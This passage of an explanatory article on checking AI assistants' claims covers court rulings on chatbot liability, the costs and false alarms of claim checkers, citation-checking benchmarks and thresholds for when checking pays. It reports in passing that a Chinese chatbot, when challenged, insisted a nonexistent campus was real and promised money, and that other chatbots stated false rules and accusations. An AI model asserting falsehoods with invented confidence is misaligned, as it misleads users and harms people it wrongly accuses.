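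Language models judged these comparisons and agreed with the students only moderately (a kappa of about 0.5), so the size of the effect on people is uncertain. If the effect runs in the same direction for people, a more accurate assistant will make fewer errors, but its users will catch a smaller share of them.

Adding outside information made errors easier to detect, but rewording the explanations or having the model state its confidence did not. For maths, the researchers compared the answer with the model's other attempts at the same problem. For factual questions, they added the results of an external fact check. An airline could do something similar by looking up the tariff before the assistant writes its explanation, but that is the check the proposal was meant to avoid.

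### Rulings against Air Canada and Google

The assumption about responsibility is a legal one, and the closest real case to the invented airline reply involved Air Canada. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date, but Air Canada did not accept applications after travel.

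The words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct rule. Moffatt bought two tickets, applied for a partial refund within a week and spent months pursuing it. An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link.

Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation. This requires that the company owed the customer a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the customer reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or from a chatbot.

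Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct information elsewhere on its website, which would leave the check to the user. The tribunal rejected this argument because Air Canada hadn't explained why its "Bereavement travel" page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to compare the two. Both statements came from the same company on the same website, so Moffatt had no reason to think that one of them was wrong and acted reasonably in relying on the chatbot.

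The tribunal awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, and 812.02 with interest and fees. (Two totals in its calculation are each off by $10, so the award seems to be $20 too low. As with a wrong fare, nothing about the totals looks odd until someone adds them up.)

The decision is a limited guide. Air Canada did not say what kind of chatbot it used, so the chatbot may not have used a language model. The decision also mentions no warning, so it shows that a link alone was not enough, but not whether a link with a warning would have been.

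Google made a similar argument in Munich two years later. A publishing house found that searching for its name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, produced an AI Overview beginning "Yes". The overview accused the publisher of luring customers into subscriptions and connected it with unrelated companies. The first source listed, a law firm's article, didn't mention the publisher.

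In its judgment of 28 May 2026, the regional court in Munich (LG München I, 2026) treated the overview as Google's own statement, not as a list of search results. The overview had its own wording and structure, and it made claims that none of the linked pages made. Google replied that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that users might be able to check, but held that a party doesn't normally escape liability for a statement just because further research could disprove it. German courts already apply this principle to newspaper headlines that people read without opening the paper.

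The court gave two more reasons. First, the overview was "a self-contained statement with independently comprehensible content", as translated by Richard Connor of the German broadcaster DW, and nothing suggested that it was unreliable. Second, the feature would be much less useful if users had to open every link before believing an overview. The second reason applies to any product that is meant to save people the trouble of reading the sources but still asks them to do that reading.

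The court also thought that Google could have checked the overview, at least by comparing it with the pages it drew on. That comparison tests whether the pages support the overview. The court did not decide whether Google had to do this before anyone complained, because the publisher had already complained by email and through Google's online form.

The court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims, with a possible fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, but did not award damages. Vetrugno notes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the order is an interim injunction. Google said on 12 June that it would appeal, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026), so a higher court may still decide differently.

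### Rulings for OpenAI and a Chinese provider

Warnings helped OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. ChatGPT wrongly said that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights foundation. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that Georgia law asks whether a reader could reasonably take the statement to describe actual facts. The court found that a reader in Riehl's position could not. He knew from experience that ChatGPT invents things, had seen OpenAI's general disclaimers, and was on the foundation's board. According to a commentary by AEI, an American think tank, ChatGPT had also responded that it couldn't open the link to the complaint and had no information from the period when the plaintiff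 filed it. Within 90 minutes Riehl knew the accusation was false.

These last warnings were much more specific than "ChatGPT can make mistakes". They told Riehl that the model hadn't read the document it was summarising, which is a reason to doubt that particular answer. The ruling is therefore weak support for a general warning at the bottom of every page.

The court had other grounds too. The legal scholar Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes its finding that Walters had no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. OpenAI's expert described its efforts to reduce errors as industry-leading, and Walters didn't dispute this. The court also refused to treat releasing a model that sometimes hallucinates as negligent in itself, because OpenAI would then be liable for every error no matter how careful it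 was. Walters also admitted he had suffered no actual damage. Goldman thinks the case was so weak that it reveals little about stronger ones. Walters apparently did not appeal.

The Hangzhou Internet Court reached a similar result in December 2025. A user named Liang had asked a Chinese chatbot about a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, it insisted that the campus was real, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan. The court has not published the judgment, but CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), an account by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, explains the reasoning in detail.

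The promise of money didn't bind the company, because a chatbot has no legal standing to make promises and the company hadn't used it to make this one. The court required proof of fault for the false information because it regards generative AI as a service, not a product subject to strict liability. It held that a provider of a general chatbot doesn't have to guarantee that every answer is accurate, but must tell users clearly about the system's limits and use the industry's usual methods to improve accuracy.

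The company had put notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and prominently in the interface, and had shown that it used several layers of safeguards. The newspaper 浙江法治报 reports in *AI提供不实信息，有没有责任？* (2026) that the court found the company had met both duties and was not at fault. The warnings would not have been enough without the safeguards. The same notices would also fall short when a professional question involves someone's safety or property, where the court expects explicit warnings at the right time and place. It expects stricter technical measures in fields such as healthcare and counselling.

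Liang also failed to show any harm. According to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, the court noted that the false information hadn't affected his later decisions. Neither side appealed, so the ruling is final.

### Why the outcomes differ

The rulings come from four legal systems, and none is from a country's highest court. They can't be combined into one rule, but they differ mostly because of whose statement it was, whether the law required fault, whether anyone relied on the statement, and whether it did harm.

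| Case | Whose statement was it? | Was the company at fault? | Did a reader rely on it? | Was there harm? | Who won? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | The airline's | Yes, it was negligent | Yes, Moffatt bought tickets | Yes, $650.88 | The customer |
| Publisher v. Google, Munich | Google's | Not needed for an injunction | Not needed for an injunction | Yes, to the publisher's reputation | The publisher, mostly |
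| Walters v. OpenAI | Not the deciding issue | No evidence of it | No, Riehl didn't believe it | None, as Walters admitted | The provider |
| Liang v. provider, Hangzhou | The promise was not the provider's | No | It didn't affect his decisions | None shown | The provider |

Nobody had lost anything in the two cases that the providers won, and no clear warning to readers appears in the rulings on the two that the companies lost. Builders therefore can't learn from these four cases what happens when a user sees a prominent warning, relies on the answer anyway and loses money.

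An airline would probably struggle to justify leaving the check to passengers. It knows its own fare rules, whereas OpenAI can't know every lawsuit and the Chinese provider can't know every campus. Reasonable care might just mean having the assistant quote the tariff. A passenger who reads a general warning also won't know which of five sentences to doubt, so the airline would still have to answer the Canadian tribunal's question about why customers should double-check. A specific warning, such as "We can't confirm that you can apply after booking", would be much stronger, because few people could reasonably rely on the advice after reading it.

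An injunction like the one in Munich doesn't require fault, so the safeguards that protected the Chinese provider would not have been a defence. Telling readers to check wouldn't help the publisher much either. A reader who believes the overview has little reason to look further and buys a book from someone else, so the publisher loses the sale.

Even a warning that protects the company does not reduce the user's loss. The company can also end up paying without a court order, as Cursor's maker did over the invented login rule.

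### Claims that users can reasonably check

The airline can reasonably leave passengers to check the claim in its reply that many airlines offer bereavement fares. Most passengers could also check the $840, but the airline can do so more reliably.

Passengers should not be left to check the deadline, the rule about close relatives or the advice to book now, because they have no reason to doubt these claims. Moffatt had a link to the right page and still spent more than a year getting the money back.

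However, the airline can't look up who died or how they were related to the passenger. Only the passenger can confirm those facts, so it makes sense to leave that check to them, as long as the reply makes clear that the relationship matters. The airline would then be responsible for stating correctly which relatives count, and the passenger for saying that the person who died was an uncle.

Users shouldn't be left to check claims that could hurt someone else. This applies to accusations against a business, such as the Munich publisher, and to legal advice, such as the MyCity chatbot's answers to landlords.

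Checking a claim can be left to some users and not to others. An airline employee who drafts replies with the tariff open can check a deadline, if the job allows time. Riehl caught ChatGPT's error because he had a link to the complaint, knew the foundation and had reason to distrust the answer. Professional experience without these advantages is not enough, since the caseworkers had plenty of it and still followed wrong suggestions. For questions with serious consequences, such as eligibility, Gosciak and colleagues suggest that caseworkers should perhaps not use a chatbot at all, and should vet or properly cite what they tell clients. A bereaved passenger who has to fly tomorrow is less able to check a claim than any of them, with no training in fare rules and very little time.

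## The argument that checking every claim is unworkable

If the airline can't leave the deadline to passengers, it could have software check every claim in every reply before showing it. This is blanket verification. It would save the airline from deciding which claims matter, and no harmful claim would escape a check because someone had thought it trivial. The case against it has five premises:

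1. Replies contain many claims.
2. Each check costs money and time.
3. Checkers make mistakes.
4. Many claims have no authoritative source.
5. Withholding or flagging correct claims harms users and teaches them to ignore flags.

### Premise 1: replies contain many claims

One of the extractors that Joko and colleagues ran on real ChatGPT conversations found 12 claims per reply and 30 per conversation. Long documents contain far more. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) evaluated deep research systems, which search the web and write long reports from what they find. Human annotators extracted 728 claims from two of these reports.

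Checking takes less work than these counts suggest, because many claims share a source. The software can check three of the five claims in the airline's reply against the tariff, which it only has to fetch once. Han and colleagues' checker groups the claims that cite the same page and judges up to 20 of them together. A builder can also reduce the number of claims by telling the model to write shorter replies.

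A computer can handle a large number of claims, but more claims take more resources to check and make it more likely that at least one check goes wrong. The argument therefore depends mostly on how many resources the checks need and how likely such an error is.

### Premise 2: each check costs money and time

VeriScore, which checks a reply claim by claim, takes about 100 seconds for an average reply, according to *VeriFastScore*. GOV.UK Chat takes 10.7 seconds to answer, and its users already want it to be faster. The delivery company DoorDash rejected one checker as too costly.

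Cost is becoming less of an obstacle to checking claims every year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of Epoch AI research, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price at which any model could reach a given benchmark score. That price fell about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

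Builders can also cut the cost through better engineering. Han and colleagues paid $12.84 per 1,000 claims when their checker judged each claim separately against whole web pages. Grouping the claims and showing the checker only the most relevant passages lowered this to $0.95 with the same F1 score, a saving about as large as that from a year of falling prices.

At $0.95 per 1,000 claims, an airline that sends 10,000 replies a day with 12 claims each would pay about $114 a day to have them judged. If prices fell 13-fold in a year, the same work would then cost about $9 a day. But the 13-fold figure is an average. Roodman and Bye found that the decline slows from 75-fold per year when a level of performance is new to 4.7-fold two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found yearly declines between 10-fold and 1,000-fold, and another that found 24.5-fold on one mathematics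 benchmark and 3.23-fold on another. Even at 3.23-fold, the airline's bill would drop to about $35 a day after a year.

These estimates come from benchmarks. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) used five, covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Checking a fare rule also requires searching for pages and sometimes paying a person to read them, and those costs may not fall at the same rate.

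Checking time is harder to reduce than the money spent, but a small model trained for the job can help. VeriFastScore describes a checker that searches once per sentence instead of once per claim. It then puts the reply and all the search results into one prompt, and an 8-billion-parameter model lists the claims and its verdicts in a single call. This makes the checker 6.6 times faster than VeriScore, at about 15 seconds per reply. GPT-4o, a more powerful model given only a few examples of the task, did much worse at reproducing VeriScore's output.

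The faster checker's verdict matched VeriScore's on 66% of claims and differed on 17.6%, and the faster checker missed another 15%. Some of the differences may be VeriScore's mistakes. The two checkers' scores for whole replies had a correlation of 0.80, which is good enough for comparing models, but an airline deciding whether to show a particular sentence needs the verdict on that sentence to be right.

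A builder can also run the checks at the same time, so the passenger waits only for the slowest one. With enough parallel calls, the delay could probably fall to a few seconds, which many passengers would accept for a refund question.

### Premise 3: checkers make mistakes

Two rates describe a checker's mistakes. The false alarm rate is the share of correct claims that it wrongly flags, and the catch rate is the share of wrong claims that it flags. Even a low false alarm rate adds up over a long reply. If f is the false alarm rate and the checker's errors are independent, the chance that an entirely correct reply of n claims gets at least one flag is:

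P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A checker that wrongly flags 5% of correct claims will flag at least one claim in 46% of correct replies with 12 claims (1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46), and in 79% of correct conversations with 30 claims.

Now suppose that 30 of every 1,000 claims are wrong and the checker catches 90% of them. It raises 27 true flags. It also flags 5% of the 970 correct claims, which adds about 48 false flags, so only about a third of its flags are right. A false alarm rate of 1% would improve matters a great deal:

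| | 5% false alarm rate | 1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct replies of 12 claims with at least one flag | 46% | 11% |
| Correct conversations of 30 claims with at least one flag | 79% | 26% |
| True flags per 1,000 claims, if 30 are wrong | 27 | 27 |
| False flags per 1,000 claims, if 30 are wrong | 48 | 10 |
| Share of flags that are right, if 30 are wrong | 36% | 74% |
| Share of flags that are right, if 8 are wrong | 13% | 42% |

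The last row uses the error rate that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.2, 0.8% of claims. When the model that writes the replies improves, the checker has fewer errors to catch but raises just as many false alarms, so a checker that was once useful can become a nuisance.

A 5% false alarm rate is also optimistic for a general checker. HallOumi, the checker used in the study of Google's health answers, wrongly flagged 24% of supported statements. At that rate, 96% of correct replies with 12 claims would get at least one flag.

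Errors tend to cluster, but the formula assumes they are independent. A checker that misreads a page will probably misjudge every claim that depends on it. Suppose the 12 claims form four groups of three, and the checker gets each group entirely right or entirely wrong. With the same 5% rate, it flags 19% of correct replies instead of 46%, and 40% of the longer conversations instead of 79%. The total number of false flags stays the same, but they are concentrated in fewer replies.

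Clustered false alarms fall mostly on a few users. If the airline extended its deadline last week and the checker still has the old tariff, the checker will flag every correct reply about the deadline and almost none about baggage. The average false alarm rate would look acceptable even though passengers who asked about the deadline got no useful answer.

Some checks rarely raise false alarms. A program can check "Your ticket cost $840" by comparing two numbers, and it will be wrong only if it has the wrong booking or the record is wrong. The arithmetic above applies to checkers that must interpret text, such as a model deciding whether a tariff supports the phrase "close relative".

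### False alarms in citation checking

Checking citations should be easier than checking most claims, because a cited paper either exists or doesn't, and public databases list millions of papers. Such checks are also needed, since the company GPTZero found made-up citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers that NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, accepted in 2025.

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tests how well automated checkers find such citations. Its test set has 1,036 real references, mostly from machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023, and 1,490 false ones covering 14 types of error. Some false references have an invented conference or a future publication date. Others are subtler, such as "Attention Is All You Want" for the famous paper "Attention Is All You Need". Most of the false references are real ones that the researchers altered, but 108 come from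 actual incidents. The test covers only whether the reference is accurate, not whether the paper supports the sentence that cites it.

The main comparison, on 1,119 of the references, covers 12 language models without search tools and a program that only looks up each paper's DOI, a permanent code for a publication. False alarm rates ranged from 4.3% to 70.2%. Here are some of the checkers, with two more elaborate designs at the end:

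| Checker | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Share of flags that are right, if 2% of citations are false | Cost per 1,000 | Typical time per citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup | 22% | 4% | 9% | Almost nothing | 1 second |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 16% | At least $3.30 | 11 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 11% | $5.00 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 4% | $1.55 | 2 seconds |
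| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 3% | $0.25 | 7 seconds |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 48% | 4% | $5.61 | 9 seconds |
| Two-stage check with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 4% | 35% | Not reported | Not reported |

The costs are estimates from list prices. The researchers regard 2% as a realistic share of a conference's citations to be false, though nobody has measured it well. At that share, even the best of the 13 independent checkers raises about five false alarms for every false citation it catches.

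The database searches raised the catch rate but left GPT-5.1 with a false alarm rate near 50%. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database lacked it, and every database lacks some real papers. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger tested the effect of this rule by applying fixed rules to three of the databases. Flagging a reference when any database lacked it gave a false alarm rate of 73%. Flagging it only when all three lacked it cut the false alarm rate to 5%, but the catch rate dropped from 84% to 25%, because an altered reference to a real paper still matches a record.

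Two-stage checking did much better. The same researchers wrote a cheap program that compares each reference with database records and settles the clear cases. It decided 882 of the 1,119 references and sent the other 237 to a language model with search tools. This result probably overstates the method's accuracy because the researchers developed the program alongside the test, and they call it an upper bound. Even at that upper bound, only about a third of the flags would be right if 2% of citations were false.

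False alarms were also more common on recent papers. Eight of the 12 models had false alarm rates between 60% and 89% on real papers from 2024 and 2025, which many of the models had not seen in training. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 41% to 76%. The rates for the two newest Claude models were only 7% and 12%, so this weakness may be fading. Similarly, an airline's checker that relies on its training data may flag a recent fare rule because it is new.

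A builder can't assume that a published false alarm rate will last. Claude Opus 4.7's rate was 7% when the researchers ran the main test in May 2026 and 15% when they repeated it in September. They attribute such shifts to changes in the hosted service. In a smaller test, rewording the prompt changed a model's rate by 10 to 37 percentage points.

Whether a citation checker is worth using depends on how many citations are false, how much harm a missed one does, and how much time people have to review the flags. A conference screening thousands of mostly honest papers needs a low false alarm rate above all. If 30% of the citations are false, as might happen with papers that someone has already reported, 72% of Claude Opus 4.7's flags would be right, and a high catch rate matters more. A high catch rate also matters more when a missed false citation would do serious damage and reviewers have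 time to check the extra flags.

### Premise 4: many claims have no authoritative source

Checkers avoid this problem partly by leaving claims out. VeriScore skips personal experiences, hypotheticals and advice. Han and colleagues sort claims into six types and check three of them. The other three are summaries of earlier parts of a report, statements that need no citation, and claims with no traceable source. Their example of the last type is a report's unsupported claim that new solar panels can survive a Category 4 hurricane, which a reader might well want to verify.

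A builder can reply that finding no source is a useful result. If nothing in the airline's records supports a 90-day deadline, the assistant shouldn't state one. The same test would have stopped Cursor's invented login rule.

This reply works only if the records are complete. No database lists every scientific paper, so a missing record is weak evidence that a paper doesn't exist. A search can also fail unnoticed. During the HALLMARK tests, one database rejected the researchers' access key. The researchers warn that a checker can treat a failed search as "no record found" and flag a real paper.

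The checker can't read some records, such as the password-protected Missouri policy memos. In other cases, no record exists anywhere. The airline, for example, has no record of how its passengers are related to the people whose funerals they attend.

### Premise 5: false flags harm users and teach them to ignore flags

A passenger who qualifies for the reduced fare may pay full price if the assistant withholds the rule. A false flag can also hurt someone who never used the product. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger point out that flagging a citation amounts to accusing a named author of making it up. At Claude Opus 4.7's false alarm rate of 15%, a paper with 40 correct references would get about six false accusations. In 2026 ICLR, another machine-learning conference, used an automated checker and rejected papers without a full review if they had confirmed fake citations. ICLR reported that the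 checker had a significant false alarm rate, so confirmation was essential.

There is less evidence that people learn to ignore flags. Ignoring them would be reasonable, because a reviewer who dismissed every flag from DeepSeek-V3.2 unread would be right 97% of the time, but HALLMARK doesn't measure how reviewers behave. The caseworkers in the Los Angeles experiment followed good and bad chatbots about equally often. If people treat flags the same way, they will keep trusting an unreliable checker and reject correct claims because of it. Ignoring flags and trusting them too much are both reasons to keep false flags rare.

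However, users don't have to see every flag. When a checker flags the deadline, the software can fetch the tariff again, run a second checker or have the model rewrite the sentence using the tariff's wording. If that resolves the flag, the false alarm delays the answer by a few seconds and the passenger never sees it. The premise applies only to the flags that remain unresolved.

### Where checking every claim works

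Blanket verification is most realistic when a document is finished before anyone reads it, as with the reports that Han and colleagues evaluate. Nobody is waiting for the next sentence, so the checker can take minutes. It works in three steps:

1. A small model, GPT-5-mini, reads the report 20 sentences at a time, extracts the claims and sorts them by type.
2. If a claim has no citation but depends on an earlier sentence that does, the software borrows that sentence's citation. For example, a sentence explaining why a type of solar cell became more efficient can borrow the citation from the sentence that reported the efficiency.
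3. The software fetches the cited pages, selects the passages most relevant to the claim, and asks the model whether they support it.

Only 62.5% of the verifiable claims had their own citation, but borrowing citations for the others extended the check to about 91% of verifiable claims. The whole evaluation, which also grades the quality of the writing and reasoning, costs $0.50 to $1.00 per report. These results are strong evidence against the idea that long documents contain too many claims to check.

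However, the 91% is a share of only the claims that Han and colleagues count as verifiable, which exclude claims with no traceable source. A report full of unsupported statements could therefore have excellent coverage. The figure also measures how many claims the checker reaches, not how many it judges correctly.

On 100 claims that two people had checked by hand, the checker's accuracy was 77.0%. They had judged 82 of the claims supported and 5 unsupported, so a program that always answered "supported" would have scored higher. The checker's accuracy was better, at 88.5%, on a set that included claims the researchers had deliberately made false, for example by changing a number. Most of its mistakes on the first set were probably false alarms. An analyst who reads the report afterwards can cope with false alarms, but an airline that withheld everything the checker flagged would lose many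 correct answers.

Checking every claim of one kind is even easier. Before filing a brief, a lawyer can have software look up every case the brief cites. Court databases cover most of the cases a brief is likely to mention, and the lawyer usually has hours to run the check. If the software wrongly flags a real case, the lawyer can find it in a minute, which is worth the time to avoid citing a fabricated one. The lookup confirms only that the case exists, so the lawyer still has to read it to see whether it supports the argument.

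An airline could do the same for prices. Each customer's ticket has a booking record, so the software can check every amount the assistant gives for that ticket against the record.

### What cheaper computing changes

Falling prices weaken the second premise most, but they also weaken the first, because even a large number of checks costs little if each one is very cheap. Within a few years, the cost of model calls probably won't be a good reason to leave a claim unchecked. Delay will matter for longer, at least in live conversations.

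Cheaper computing also helps with checkers' mistakes, but less reliably. Suppose the airline can afford two checkers and acts only when both flag a claim. If each has a 5% false alarm rate and a 90% catch rate, and their errors are independent, the combined false alarm rate is 0.25% and the catch rate is 81%. Of 1,000 claims with 30 wrong, the pair would raise about 24 true flags and 2 false ones. That would nearly solve the problem of false alarms, but the pair would miss about three more errors than a single checker.

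Two language models are rarely that independent. Most of the models in HALLMARK wrongly flagged recent papers, and a second model with the same weakness would often confirm the first one's mistake. A second check adds more if it uses different evidence, such as the tariff itself instead of a model's memory of it.

Lower prices can't supply a record that doesn't exist, so the fourth premise still holds. Builders can weaken it by writing down rules that employees know but have never recorded, though this takes people's time.

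The fifth premise also depends on the cost of people's time, which isn't falling 13-fold each year. The airline with 10,000 replies a day has 120,000 claims to check, so a 5% false alarm rate would produce about 6,000 false flags a day. If an employee needed two minutes to resolve each one, the work would take 200 hours a day, or about 25 full-time employees, while the checker itself costs $114 a day to run. A 1% false alarm rate would reduce the number of employees to five.

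The airline can also reduce false alarms without a better checker. If a model with a 5% false alarm rate checks all five claims in the bereavement reply, it will flag at least one claim in 23% of correct replies. If the airline skips the background fact about other airlines and compares the price directly with the booking record, the model checks only three claims, and the share falls to 14%.

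## Setting the threshold for checking a claim

The airline avoids some false alarms by not checking the background fact about other airlines. To decide whether to check each kind of claim its assistant produces, it needs a rule that weighs the loss a check is likely to prevent against the check's cost and the harm from its false alarms.

### Deriving the rule

The rule uses six quantities:

- p is the chance that the claim is wrong.
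- L is the average loss when a wrong claim reaches a user. The average includes users who notice the error or ignore the claim, so L already reflects the harm factors.
- s is the checker's catch rate.
- f is its false alarm rate.
- B is the loss from withholding a correct claim.
- c is the cost of one check, including any delay.

If the airline shows the claim unchecked, the expected loss is p · L. If it checks first and withholds whatever the checker flags, it pays c every time. A wrong claim slips past the checker with probability p(1 − s) and costs L. The checker flags a correct claim with probability (1 − p)f, and withholding it costs B. Checking is therefore worthwhile when

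p · L > c + p(1 − s)L + (1 − p)fB

which simplifies to

p · s · L > c + (1 − p) · f · B

The left side is the loss that the check prevents. The right side is the cost of the check plus the expected harm from false alarms. A checker's overall accuracy isn't enough for this calculation, because missing a false claim and flagging a true one do different amounts of harm. *Verify to Amplify* (2026), a theoretical paper on checking models' reasoning, likewise assigns separate penalties to accepting wrong reasoning and rejecting correct reasoning.

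The rule leaves out any loss from a caught error. After a check catches a wrong deadline, the passenger still needs the right one, and finding it takes time. If each caught error causes a loss of K, the break-even value of L rises by K.

Suppose 3% of claims are wrong (p = 0.03), the checker catches 90% of them (s = 0.9) and it wrongly flags 5% of correct claims (f = 0.05). Withholding a correct claim costs $0.50 and a check costs $0.01. The right side is then about 3.4 cents, of which false alarms account for 2.4 cents. Dividing by p · s gives a break-even L of about $1.27. If checks were free, L would still be about $0.90, so most of the threshold comes from false alarms.

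The bar moves a great deal when one of the numbers changes:

| Change from the example | Break-even L | Break-even L if checks were free |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.27 | $0.90 |
| False alarm rate of 1% | $0.55 | $0.18 |
| Only 0.8% of claims are wrong | $4.83 | $3.44 |
| Withholding a correct claim costs $5 | $9.35 | $8.98 |
| A check costs 18 cents | $7.56 | $0.90 |

A more accurate model raises the threshold for checking a claim, because the checker has fewer errors to catch. According to *HALLMARK*, checking citations with a language model is likewise useful mainly when false citations are common or a person filters out the false alarms afterwards.

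The 18 cents is a high estimate because it is the cost of fact-checking a whole article and includes web searches, which an airline doesn't need when it reads its own tariff. The figure comes from *VEX-Bench* (2026), which used an AI agent to check misinformation written by other models. Checking an article by GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost an estimated 17 to 18 cents, about 13 times as much as generating it. Web searches, at 2.5 cents each, made up roughly two-thirds of that cost.

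### Applying the rule to the airline's reply

If the background fact about other airlines is wrong, the average passenger might lose 2 cents' worth of time. With the numbers above, checking it would cost 3.4 cents and prevent an expected loss of about a twentieth of a cent, so the airline should leave it unchecked.

The refund deadline is very different. In the earlier example, 5% of passengers noticed the wrong deadline, and 20% of the others filed too late and lost $150 each. The average loss was $28.50 per passenger who read the wrong deadline. A check would prevent an expected loss of 77 cents, over 20 times its cost.

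Withholding a correct deadline probably costs a grieving passenger more than $0.50, but the check would still be worthwhile unless that cost exceeded about $15. Most passengers could phone the airline for less trouble than that. The deadline is also the same for everyone, so the airline can check it once a day, have an employee resolve any flag, and reuse the result in every reply, which brings the cost per reply close to zero.

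A wrong ticket price does less harm than a wrong deadline, but the price is much easier to check. If a database lookup costs a tenth of a cent and is almost never wrong, the break-even L is about 3 cents, even with only a 3% chance of error. Without the booking record, the chance of error is far higher, so the break-even L is even lower.

### Two-stage checking

A builder can also lower the threshold by running a cheap checker on every claim and an expensive one only on the claims the first one flags. Suppose the checker in the example costs a tenth of a cent per claim instead of a full cent. It flags about 7.6% of claims. A second checker, at 18 cents per claim, then clears 90% of the false alarms and confirms 95% of the real errors. The average cost is about 1.5 cents per claim, the false alarm rate falls to 0.5%, and the break-even L falls from $1.27 to about $0.66.

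DoorDash was using this design by 2024 in a support chatbot for its delivery workers. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation*, explain that the company first tried a more sophisticated checker, but it was slow and used too many tokens. They replaced it with two steps:

1. A program compares the reply with successive passages of the relevant help article and measures how similar they are in meaning. A close match passes.
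2. If the reply fails that test, a language model reads it together with the articles and the conversation. The model judges whether the articles support the reply, whether it fits the conversation and whether it complies with company policy.

Jia and colleagues report that the system reduced hallucinations by 90% and potentially severe compliance problems by 99%. They don't give the original error rates or explain how they counted, so another company can't assume it would get the same results.

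In this design, an error that passes the first checker never reaches the second. This is a particular problem with similarity tests, which could easily pass a wrong deadline because "You can claim within 90 days of travel" is very similar to a tariff that allows 30 days. An entailment test suits the first stage better. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that small entailment models matched or beat language models prompted to score claims, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

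### Accept, reject or escalate

If the weak checker returns a score instead of a pass or fail, the software can treat confident and doubtful verdicts differently. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) studies software that accepts an answer, rejects it, or sends it to a strong check, such as a human expert. The paper assumes the strong check is always right.

They prove that if the score w is the true chance that the answer is right, the best policy is to pick the cheapest of the three actions. Translated into dollars for the airline, with C as the cost of a strong check, the expected costs are:

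- (1 − w) · L for showing the claim
- w · B for withholding it
- C for the strong check

Suppose L is $28.50 for the refund deadline, withholding a correct deadline costs $5, and having an employee look it up costs $1. The software should show the deadline if its score is above about 0.965, withhold it if the score is below 0.20, and ask the employee in between. The background fact should never go to the employee, since showing it costs at most 2 cents.

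For this to work well, a checker that takes little compute must give scores that are calibrated, so that claims scored 0.8 are right 80% of the time, and sharp, meaning often close to 0 or 1. A checker that gave every claim a score of 0.97 because 97% of claims are right would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not help separate right claims from wrong ones.

Builders rarely know whether their scores are calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues also developed a method that doesn't require it. It starts with two rough thresholds and adjusts them using the results of strong checks. When a strong check finds that an answer was wrong, the threshold for acceptance, t, changes like this:

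t ← t + η · (1[w > t] − α) / q

The term 1[w > t] is 1 if the answer's score was above the threshold and 0 otherwise. The builder chooses η, the step size, and α, the share of wrong answers that may get through without a strong check. The last term, q, is the probability that an answer in that range of scores gets a strong check.

For example, let η be 0.01 and α be 0.15. Every answer with a middling score gets a strong check, so q is 1, and each wrong answer found there lowers the threshold for acceptance by 0.0015. Above that threshold, the software might run a strong check on one answer in ten, chosen at random, so q is 0.1, and each wrong answer found raises the threshold by 0.085. These movements balance out when 15% of wrong answers score above the threshold. The threshold for rejection moves similarly when a strong check finds a right answer.

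The random checks are essential. Without them, the software would get feedback only on doubtful answers and would never be corrected for accepting wrong ones. DoorDash has a team that reviews random transcripts, which can reveal the same kind of missed error.

Kiyani and colleagues tested the method on Sudoku puzzles, which a language model filled in one digit at a time. They set the same limit for wrong digits accepted and right digits rejected:

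| Method | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap check only | 33.6% | 0 |
| Both, with a 10% limit | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Both, with a 5% limit | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Both, with a 1% limit | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Strong check on every digit | 44.2% | 5.32 |

With a 1% limit, the model solved nearly as many puzzles as it did with a strong check on every digit, but used 46% fewer strong checks. The reduction was smaller on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, because the scores from the weak check were less decisive. On those problems, the method reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% accuracy with 2.8 checks.

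### Choosing among several cheap checkers

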